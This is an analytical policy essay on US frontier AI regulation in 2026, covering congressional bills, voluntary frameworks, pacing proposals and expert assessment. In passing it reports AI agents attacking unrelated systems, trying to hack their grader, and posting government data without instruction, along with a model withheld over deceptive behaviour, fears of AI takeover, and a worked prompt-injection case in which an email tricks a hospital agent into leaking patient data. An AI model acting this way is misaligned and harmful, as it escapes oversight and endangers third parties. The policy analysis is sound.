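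Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a 269-page draft of a broader law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The July bill scaled developers' duties to their size and relied on independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

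Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The bill covers internal use as well as release, so an American regulator would be less likely to face the EU's argument about models a company has never sold.

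Hashim and colleagues see the 18-month delay before most measures start as the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. That is still quicker than the EU, which allowed two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the first day it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would partly cover the gap. But to use them well, the Secretary has to know that a model is dangerous, and if the government's evaluators start only when the later measures take effect, the Secretary will have to learn this from the companies or by chance. Congress could bring some duties forward, because companies can report incidents, keep test records and give officials access without a new standard.

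Passing any of the bills will be difficult. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bills will still need Republican support, because most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster and the president can veto what passes. So far, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

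### Legal uncertainty

Companies can reasonably object that a rule designed to change is hard to plan for, especially when it relies on words like "adequate". A duty may also depend on a test that nobody has developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, including outside audits and evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist.

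One reply is that companies have no certainty without an AI law either. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission has used its consumer protection powers to demand documents about AI security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Officials who lack a suitable law will use whatever law they have, and the result is even harder for companies to predict than a vague duty.

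Legislators can also reduce the uncertainty by giving notice before a revision takes effect and protecting companies that followed the code in force at the time. They can start with reporting and access duties, and add pass-or-fail requirements once testers have methods that work. This answers the objection well for the early duties, but less well for the power to block a release. A regulator that blocks a release may have to defend the decision in court with a test result whose assumptions the company's lawyers will attack.

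### Capture by large firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that the rules serve the industry. Revisable rules may make capture easier, because each revision is another chance to lobby, often in a technical procedure that few journalists follow. Unlike a small company or a charity, a large company can send staff to every consultation.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic defended the proposals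 as sensible policies it had openly advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replies that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The word "imminent" supports that criticism, because an evaluation can show that a model is able to help with an attack but seldom that someone is about to carry one out.

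Supporters of binding rules answer that companies have even more influence over voluntary policies, which they write themselves. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If industry weakened the federal rules, a state could still keep stricter ones. Congress could also let the agency tighten a requirement on its own but require a vote to loosen one. That would protect against lobbying but could leave some rules too strict for decades, as happened with the Delaney Clause.

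### Agencies without staff

A regulator also needs people who can do the testing. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July 2026. The Commission gained its powers in August, sent its requests in October, and may open proceedings in December or January. Some of that time is ordinary legal caution, and the Commission has not blamed a lack of staff. Even so, a formal investigation would begin five months or more after the disclosure, which is slow for a technology that changes within months.

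Legislators have proposed two ways around the problem. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would have independent organisations do the testing, since they can hire faster and pay more than a government can. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine a model without sending a letter and waiting weeks for an answer. Private testers may depend on the companies for access or fees, and government evaluators depend on Congress for their salaries. Both groups would also compete with each other and with the AI companies for the same specialists.

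The objection is therefore strongest against a law that creates duties without a budget to enforce them. A legislature could fund the agency's testers in the same law that sets the compliance date for companies, and set an earlier date for the testers to be in place. Otherwise officials will have little choice but to rely on what companies report about themselves.

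## The case for waiting and relying on voluntary measures

Officials who cannot yet test a model well are poorly equipped to write rules about testing it. Some people conclude that governments should delay binding AI rules, let companies and officials learn from voluntary testing, and rely on existing laws to address most harms.

### Reasons to wait

Legislators write rules for the technology they know. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not define general-purpose AI, so if Parliament and the Council had passed it quickly, they would probably have had to amend it as soon as ChatGPT appeared. A mistake in a statute can last for decades, as the American ban on cancer-causing food additives did. Companies that have paid to comply with a bad rule may defend it, because it keeps out newcomers that have not yet spent the money.

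Existing law also covers much of the harm AI can do. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2025) counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and similar documents at the federal level alone. Regulators can also use their consumer protection powers and recall dangerous products, and courts have decided many cases about algorithmic discrimination. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a person or a model made the decision. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network commits a crime, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions of this kind.

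This argument is weaker for the breaches of summer 2026. The main American laws against hacking and fraud apply to people who act knowingly or with intent, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have meant their agents to break into outside systems. Criminal law also mostly takes effect after the damage is done, which may be good enough for a fraud but not for an attack on a power grid.

Some supporters of waiting worry more about political power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if the White House vets models before release, it can extract concessions from companies, because they earn nothing from a model until officials approve it. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict what a model may say.

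### The value of keeping an option open

Rinehart takes the main argument for waiting from finance, where a "real option" is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether demand holds up. If it builds now and demand collapses, it can't get its money back, so the chance to wait is worth something. Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who point out that such a company is choosing between adopting now and deciding later, so waiting doesn't mean rejecting the investment.

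Regulators are in the same position. If they adopt a rule today, they lose the chance to choose a better one next year, and Rinehart argues that they should count this loss in the rule's cost. The blog Technology Liberation Front made a similar point in 2018, but the finance version lets us ask how much waiting is worth.

Suppose, for example, that a rule costs 10 units, which nobody can recover later. There is an even chance that the rule suits the technology and prevents harm worth 30 units; otherwise, it prevents nothing. Adopting the rule now therefore has an expected value of 5 units (half of 30, minus 10).

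Suppose instead that legislators wait until they know whether the rule fits. Half the time it doesn't, so they do nothing and avoid the cost. Otherwise they adopt it and gain 30 − 10 = 20. On average, waiting is worth 10, twice as much as acting now.

But some of the harm, D out of the 30, occurs while legislators wait. They lose D only in the half of cases where the rule would have worked, so waiting is worth 10 − D/2. This is more than the 5 from acting now only when D is below 10, so waiting is better if less than a third of the preventable harm occurs during the wait.

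The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting wins while D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 − D/2 | 10 |
| The rule has only a 40% chance of suiting the technology | 2 | 8 − 0.4D | 15 |
| Legislators can repeal a bad rule and recover 6 of the 10 | 8 | 10 − D/2 | 4 |
| Legal uncertainty costs companies 2 during the wait | 5 | 8 − D/2 | 6 |
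| Legislators learn nothing by waiting | 5 | 5 − D/2 | Waiting never wins |

The possibility of repeal matters most in the dispute with people who want binding rules that legislators can revise. Waiting is valuable because a bad rule is hard to undo, so anything that makes a rule easier to undo weakens the case for waiting. If repeal could reverse all the harm a rule had done, waiting would have no advantage. Repealing a duty to report incidents would leave little lasting harm, but repealing a licensing rule would not bring back a start-up that failed because it could not get a licence. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for licensing than for reporting.

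Rinehart accepts that waiting has a downside for companies, which face legal uncertainty while the regulator keeps its options open. Rinehart thinks this explains why Meta has supported a federal law on children's apps, which would be easier to comply with than a series of state laws and court cases.

### Faster growth in capabilities

The speed of AI progress affects the sum mainly through D. If preventable harm stays at 0.5 a month, legislators can wait 20 months before D reaches 10. If the monthly harm starts at 0.5 but doubles every three months, as models improve and more people use them, D is only 4.5 after six months. Legislators may then think they have plenty of time, but D passes 10 in the ninth month.

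Harm may grow more slowly than capabilities, because defenders get better models too and some dangerous abilities may never lead to an attack. But if harm is accelerating, legislators who judge how long they can wait by the harm seen so far will tend to wait too long.

Faster progress also strengthens the case for waiting in one way, because a rule that legislators write this year is less likely to suit next year's models. In the table, lowering the chance of a good fit from 50% to 40% raises the limit on D from 10 to 15. But what legislators learn while waiting also goes out of date faster. If they learn little from a year of study about the models released at the end of it, their situation is close to the last row of the table, and they gain nothing from the delay. Fast progress is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but not to avoid simple duties such as reporting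 incidents. Those duties do not depend on how a particular model works, and they supply the information that legislators are waiting for.

Rinehart answers people who think the risks are too high to wait by arguing that regulators already have strong tools and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. The claim about detection holds only if there is time to act between the warning and the harm. A single catastrophe could raise D from almost nothing to 30 in a day, and nobody could reverse it.

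Detection also needs tests and people to run them. PYMNTS, a business news site, quotes Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology. In June 2026 Khan complained that officials had been dismissive of the risks, so they had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they now needed. A government that wants to keep the option of regulating later has to do this preparation and hiring in advance.

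### Executive Order 14409

American federal policy in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of this view. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the Trump administration, which had promised not to burden the industry, began to plan a response. Trump called off a stricter order in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that presidential adviser David Sacks then helped keep its replacement voluntary and shorten the government's testing period. That period fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

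On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which also carries out its own hacking operations, decides which models exceed the threshold.

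The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also work with officials to choose these partners. The partners then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar model.

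The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a legal site, notes that to create such a system lawfully, the administration would have had to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new law from Congress.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House refused to disclose what they had written. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The order classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework itself. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models it covers.

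According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to send models that were nearly ready for release, instead of early versions.

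### Export controls and the limited release of GPT-5.6

The review soon stopped being voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, OpenAI did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

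*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, as does Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute. They are right about the effect, at least for June and July, although OpenAI was legally free to refuse.

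The episode counts against waiting, even though supporters of waiting can fairly say they never asked for it, because it suggests what officials will do if a worrying model arrives before there is a law to deal with it. The administration improvised with powers that Congress had created to control exports. Companies had no published criteria to meet, and the president gained much of the leverage that the James Madison Institute had warned about. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. A statute with public criteria and a right to appeal to a court would protect against that better than no statute.

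### The White House accord of September 2026

The administration's second voluntary measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence), followed the summer's breaches. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The accord has four layers of controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories set no dates at first, but agreed on some with the government's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

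| Layer | What the company promises | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
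| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other three layers and receive their reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The layers are sensible. If the people who run a control miss a fault, the checking team may find it, and if company politics keep the team quiet, the outside auditor can still tell the directors. The promise to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways also addresses what went wrong that summer more directly than anything in the June order.

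The dates are less convincing. A company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but it doesn't need minimum standards for its controls until a month later, and it writes those standards itself. An auditor who finds the standards too weak may be able to say only that the company meets them. The companies have also set no deadline for finishing the audits. None of the four layers involves a regulator, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Trump has also considered setting up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

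The signatories disagree with some of the president's advisers about what comes next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The option argument supports Amodei, because waiting has value only if somebody may later act on what they have learned. The accord allows for this and includes an acknowledgement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The law firm Skadden had already suggested, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), that the June framework could become a basis for fuller federal oversight.

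For that to happen, Congress has to find out how the voluntary measures are working. Under the accord, auditors report to company boards, and the White House shares its framework only with participating companies, so neither arrangement guarantees that legislators learn anything. The administration could quickly fix part of this by explaining how its programme works. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide that information.

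### Speed and three gaps

Voluntary measures are fast. Federal agencies wrote their framework in 60 days, and the accord's signatories gave themselves about three months to hire an auditor. The EU needed far longer for its code of practice and its first harmonised AI standard, and the US Congress has not yet passed any of its bills on frontier AI. An assessor who gets access to a company in January can start finding faults that, under a better-designed scheme, no one would look for until 2028.

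*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order could leave dangerous models unexamined if developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The leading American companies have cooperated so far, which makes refusal less of a concern among them than among other companies. Companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and Chinese developers, whose open models many American companies use, are outside both schemes. A newcomer that caught up with the leaders next year would have made no promises. Nobody can tell how much of the leaders' cooperation results from goodwill and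 how much from the export controls on Anthropic.

The criteria already look too narrow. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O’Brien), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urges the government to also consider abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to the automation of AI research. The accord covers biological and chemical risks, but the companies set the standards for those risks.

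The same researchers worry that the NSA will overlook models that companies use internally and never plan to release. The 30-day review begins shortly before a planned release to partners, when the company may already have been running the model for months. The breaches of summer 2026 happened during companies' own testing, when the government may not have seen the models at all. Outside assessors cannot check how serious the gap is, because they know neither the threshold nor the test. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to do well on it, but also means that nobody outside the process can point out a bad assumption in the benchmark.

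Thirty days may be enough to run a set of automated tests, but probably not to find out everything a model can do with skilled prompting and good tools. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. Government testers will also have to share the 30 days with officials who want to use the model for defence. The order gives the testers no money beyond existing budgets.

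Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens if officials have not finished by the end. The article recommends a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model. That would protect companies from indefinite delay, but it would also allow a model's release whenever the testers were too few or too slow to finish. The order does not require a developer to act even when the testers finish on time and find something dangerous.

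## The case for holding back development until safety can be shown

Under the American voluntary review, a developer is free to release a model regardless of what the testers find. Supporters of restraint would instead require the developer to show that the next step is safe before taking it. If oversight were slow, development would have to wait.

### Slowing AI to the speed of oversight

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists three abilities that safe AI development depends on: making more capable systems safe ("safety progress"), tracking the danger ("risk evaluation"), and slowing or steering development when safety requires it ("capability restraint"). Restraint matters most when the other two fall behind. Standards committees need years, and no reform is likely to cut that to the few months between frontier models.

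Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved towards this view during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June, Amodei complained that political institutions are far too slow for AI. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted to slow the technology as well, for two reasons. AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. And in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that scored them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a possible AI takeover on the same timescale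 and wants a pause until security and alignment are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. (Alignment means getting a model to act reliably as its developers intend.)

The argument for placing the burden of proof on developers starts with uncertainty about what a new model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained and tested it. Outsiders can hardly prove in advance that such a model is dangerous, so if the burden were on them, it would be released by default, whereas requiring the developer to prove safety would halt development until it could do so. The developer also has the best access to the evidence and earns the profits, while other people bear much of the harm from a mistake.

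A rule like this will sometimes stop a harmless model. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, accepts this because the stakes of over-regulation are tiny compared with those of under-regulation, and because people are unlikely to permanently abandon a valuable technology after a pause. The option argument for delaying regulation then supports a pause instead, because a society can normally restart AI development later but can't undo a catastrophe.

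### Thresholds, justified tests and speed limits

Companies have relied mainly on capability thresholds. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and more than 16 companies had committed to safety plans by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Typically, a company identifies a dangerous ability and a weaker "precursor" ability that should appear first, then tests its models for the precursor. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If a model shows the precursor, the company stops developing or deploying it until it has stronger safeguards. This works only if there is a large enough gap between the two abilities for testers to detect the precursor before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict the size of that gap, or whether there will be one.

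A threshold also gives a developer little reason to test hard, because a model that scores low on a badly designed test stays below the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart would therefore require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. Development would stop if the evaluations showed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the reviewers would have to judge the assumptions very likely to hold. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that many of these assumptions could not be justified well, particularly for harm that a model might initiate itself, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have had to halt much of frontier development at once.

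Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow avoids the need to judge each model separately. The SAFE AI Act would let the US government impose such limits, and people who favour slowing down have suggested two ways to do it. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones.

The other way is to limit computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Each company would log every job it runs on its chips and classify the job by whether it improves capabilities. The company would publish the totals, an independent auditor would check them, and a cap would limit the share of computing power used to improve capabilities. In their example, a company cuts capabilities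 research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers.

An auditor can count chip-hours without knowing whether any model is dangerous, which is a great advantage while tests for danger are poor. But the auditor still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit there are many edge cases. A cap on computing power also can't stop researchers from finding ways to use it more efficiently.

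### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted training twice in three months. The first halt followed the Hugging Face breach in July and seems to have lasted two weeks, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). The second came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition puts the burden of proof on the developer but also lets the developer decide when it has met that burden.

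On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI called this a delay, but *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company had scrapped the release. Either way, OpenAI held back a product it had already paid to build, which is better evidence of restraint than a promise about future models.

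Anthropic acted without a new incident. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects such as alignment. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

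### How much time the delays gain

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly does the research that produces better AI. The forecasters compare when a milestone arrives with and without a policy. Their inputs are uncertain, so they get a range of answers and report the middle one. For the training delay, they assumed Anthropic's other research and development would continue.

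That assumption explains most of the result. During the six weeks, researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, then apply what they learn when the training run begins. Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But a waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects add up.

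| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
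| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

These figures are less independent than they look. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and everyone else in the table works for the project, which wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic has offered. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. The estimates for the longer waits, however, generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers because a single late start should gain less time than a delay repeated for every model.

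The estimate also leaves out security, which Anthropic gave as the reason for the delay. If six weeks of security work prevent the theft of a model's weights, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a company that delays alone may lose much of its lead while dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later.

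Some supporters of restraint therefore dismiss the whole offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe option is to stop.

### Rivals and open-weight models

The AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by continuing while the others wait. Anthropic made much the same point in June, saying that a pause would work only if the leading labs took part and could show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician,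 told the magazine that Amodei really wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". The November delay is some evidence against that, but not much if it sets the company back only six weeks.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Turning that support into an agreement is harder, because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help, according to Amodei. A law would solve this problem within one country by slowing every company at once. Amodei's second essay asks Congress for the waiting period and for a government power to block both the training and the release of dangerous models. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that nobody has yet worked out how to enforce such limits, and that politicians will turn to a flawed version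 if a crisis comes first.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. Some of these developers publish their models' weights, and once people have downloaded a model, no regulator can recall it. If the leaders stop for a year, anyone may be able to download a model as dangerous as the one they held back by the time they resume.

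Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also published by the AI Futures Project, that the American lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress comes from following American progress. If so, slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. This reply is good for the first months of a slowdown but weakens as the Chinese companies catch up. Lifland accepts that safety needs many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead. Lifland would have the United States pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

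Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from MIRI, have drafted such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the plan concerns verification. The governments are a long way from signing anything like it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

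### The costs of stopping and restarting

Delaying AI also delays any good it can do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that forecast is right, each year of delay will mean many more deaths, and supporters of a long pause have to argue that it would remove an even larger risk.

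A pause can also become more dangerous the longer it lasts. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, researchers would publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that unused algorithms and computing power would accumulate during the delay. A project that secretly broke the agreement could combine them and might reach superintelligence within a week.

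This objection is serious for a pause of many years but weak for a delay of weeks, because little can accumulate in that time. Its strength against a cap on capabilities research is somewhere in between. A company that has moved its chips to serving customers could quickly move them back to research, so the auditors would have to keep watching for as long as the cap lasted.

### Using the time

Amodei opposed the calls for a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people or act as agents well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Today's models can, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts a year or two will be enough to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence.

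Delaying development helps only if companies use the time for the right work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use their slowdowns to build serious preventative controls, which "still seem to be missing". Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is a better sign than the delay, because it increases the amount of safety work as well as the time available. However, we can't tell from the number of people whether their work will succeed.

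Westover objects to requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to stop development if it fails. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Strict auditors may therefore halt development for so long that an adversary overtakes the company. Westover thinks auditors are more likely to give in to commercial pressure and approve dangerous models on weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before.

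Westover would instead limit the growth of capabilities immediately, for example by banning companies from using any model less than six months old in AI research, and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. This order is better because the breaches of summer 2026 are already enough reason to slow down, and a regulator can enforce an age limit on models without first settling whether each one is safe. But to decide when to lift the limit, the regulator will eventually need convincing evidence of safety, which developers can't yet provide.

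## The case for relying on expert assessors more than on fixed checklists

Nobody can yet show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, but hospitals, companies and governments still have to decide which models to use. A checklist lists the dangers its writers knew about, while an assessor who understands the system can also ask what has changed since the list was written. Some people therefore want to put less effort into detailed requirements and more into finding assessors who can judge systems the requirements don't yet cover.

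### One product, two assessments

In a compliance-based assessment, the assessor checks whether a product has each control on a list. In a principles-based assessment, the assessor starts from a goal and looks for an argument, backed by evidence, that the product achieves it.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent that reads patients' emails and books their appointments. The first assessor checks the agent against a list of ordinary security controls. It passes because the supplier encrypts the data, makes staff log in with a password and a code from their phone, records every login and has removed the default passwords.

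The second assessor starts from the principle that only authorised users should be able to reach the product's data and functions, and so asks who can make the agent act. Staff can, but so can anyone who emails it. A stranger might hide a request for tomorrow's appointment list in an email about a sore knee, and the agent might send the list. This could happen even with every control on the first assessor's list working, because the stranger never logged in. The second assessor would want the supplier to show that the agent can't send patient data to a new address without staff approval.

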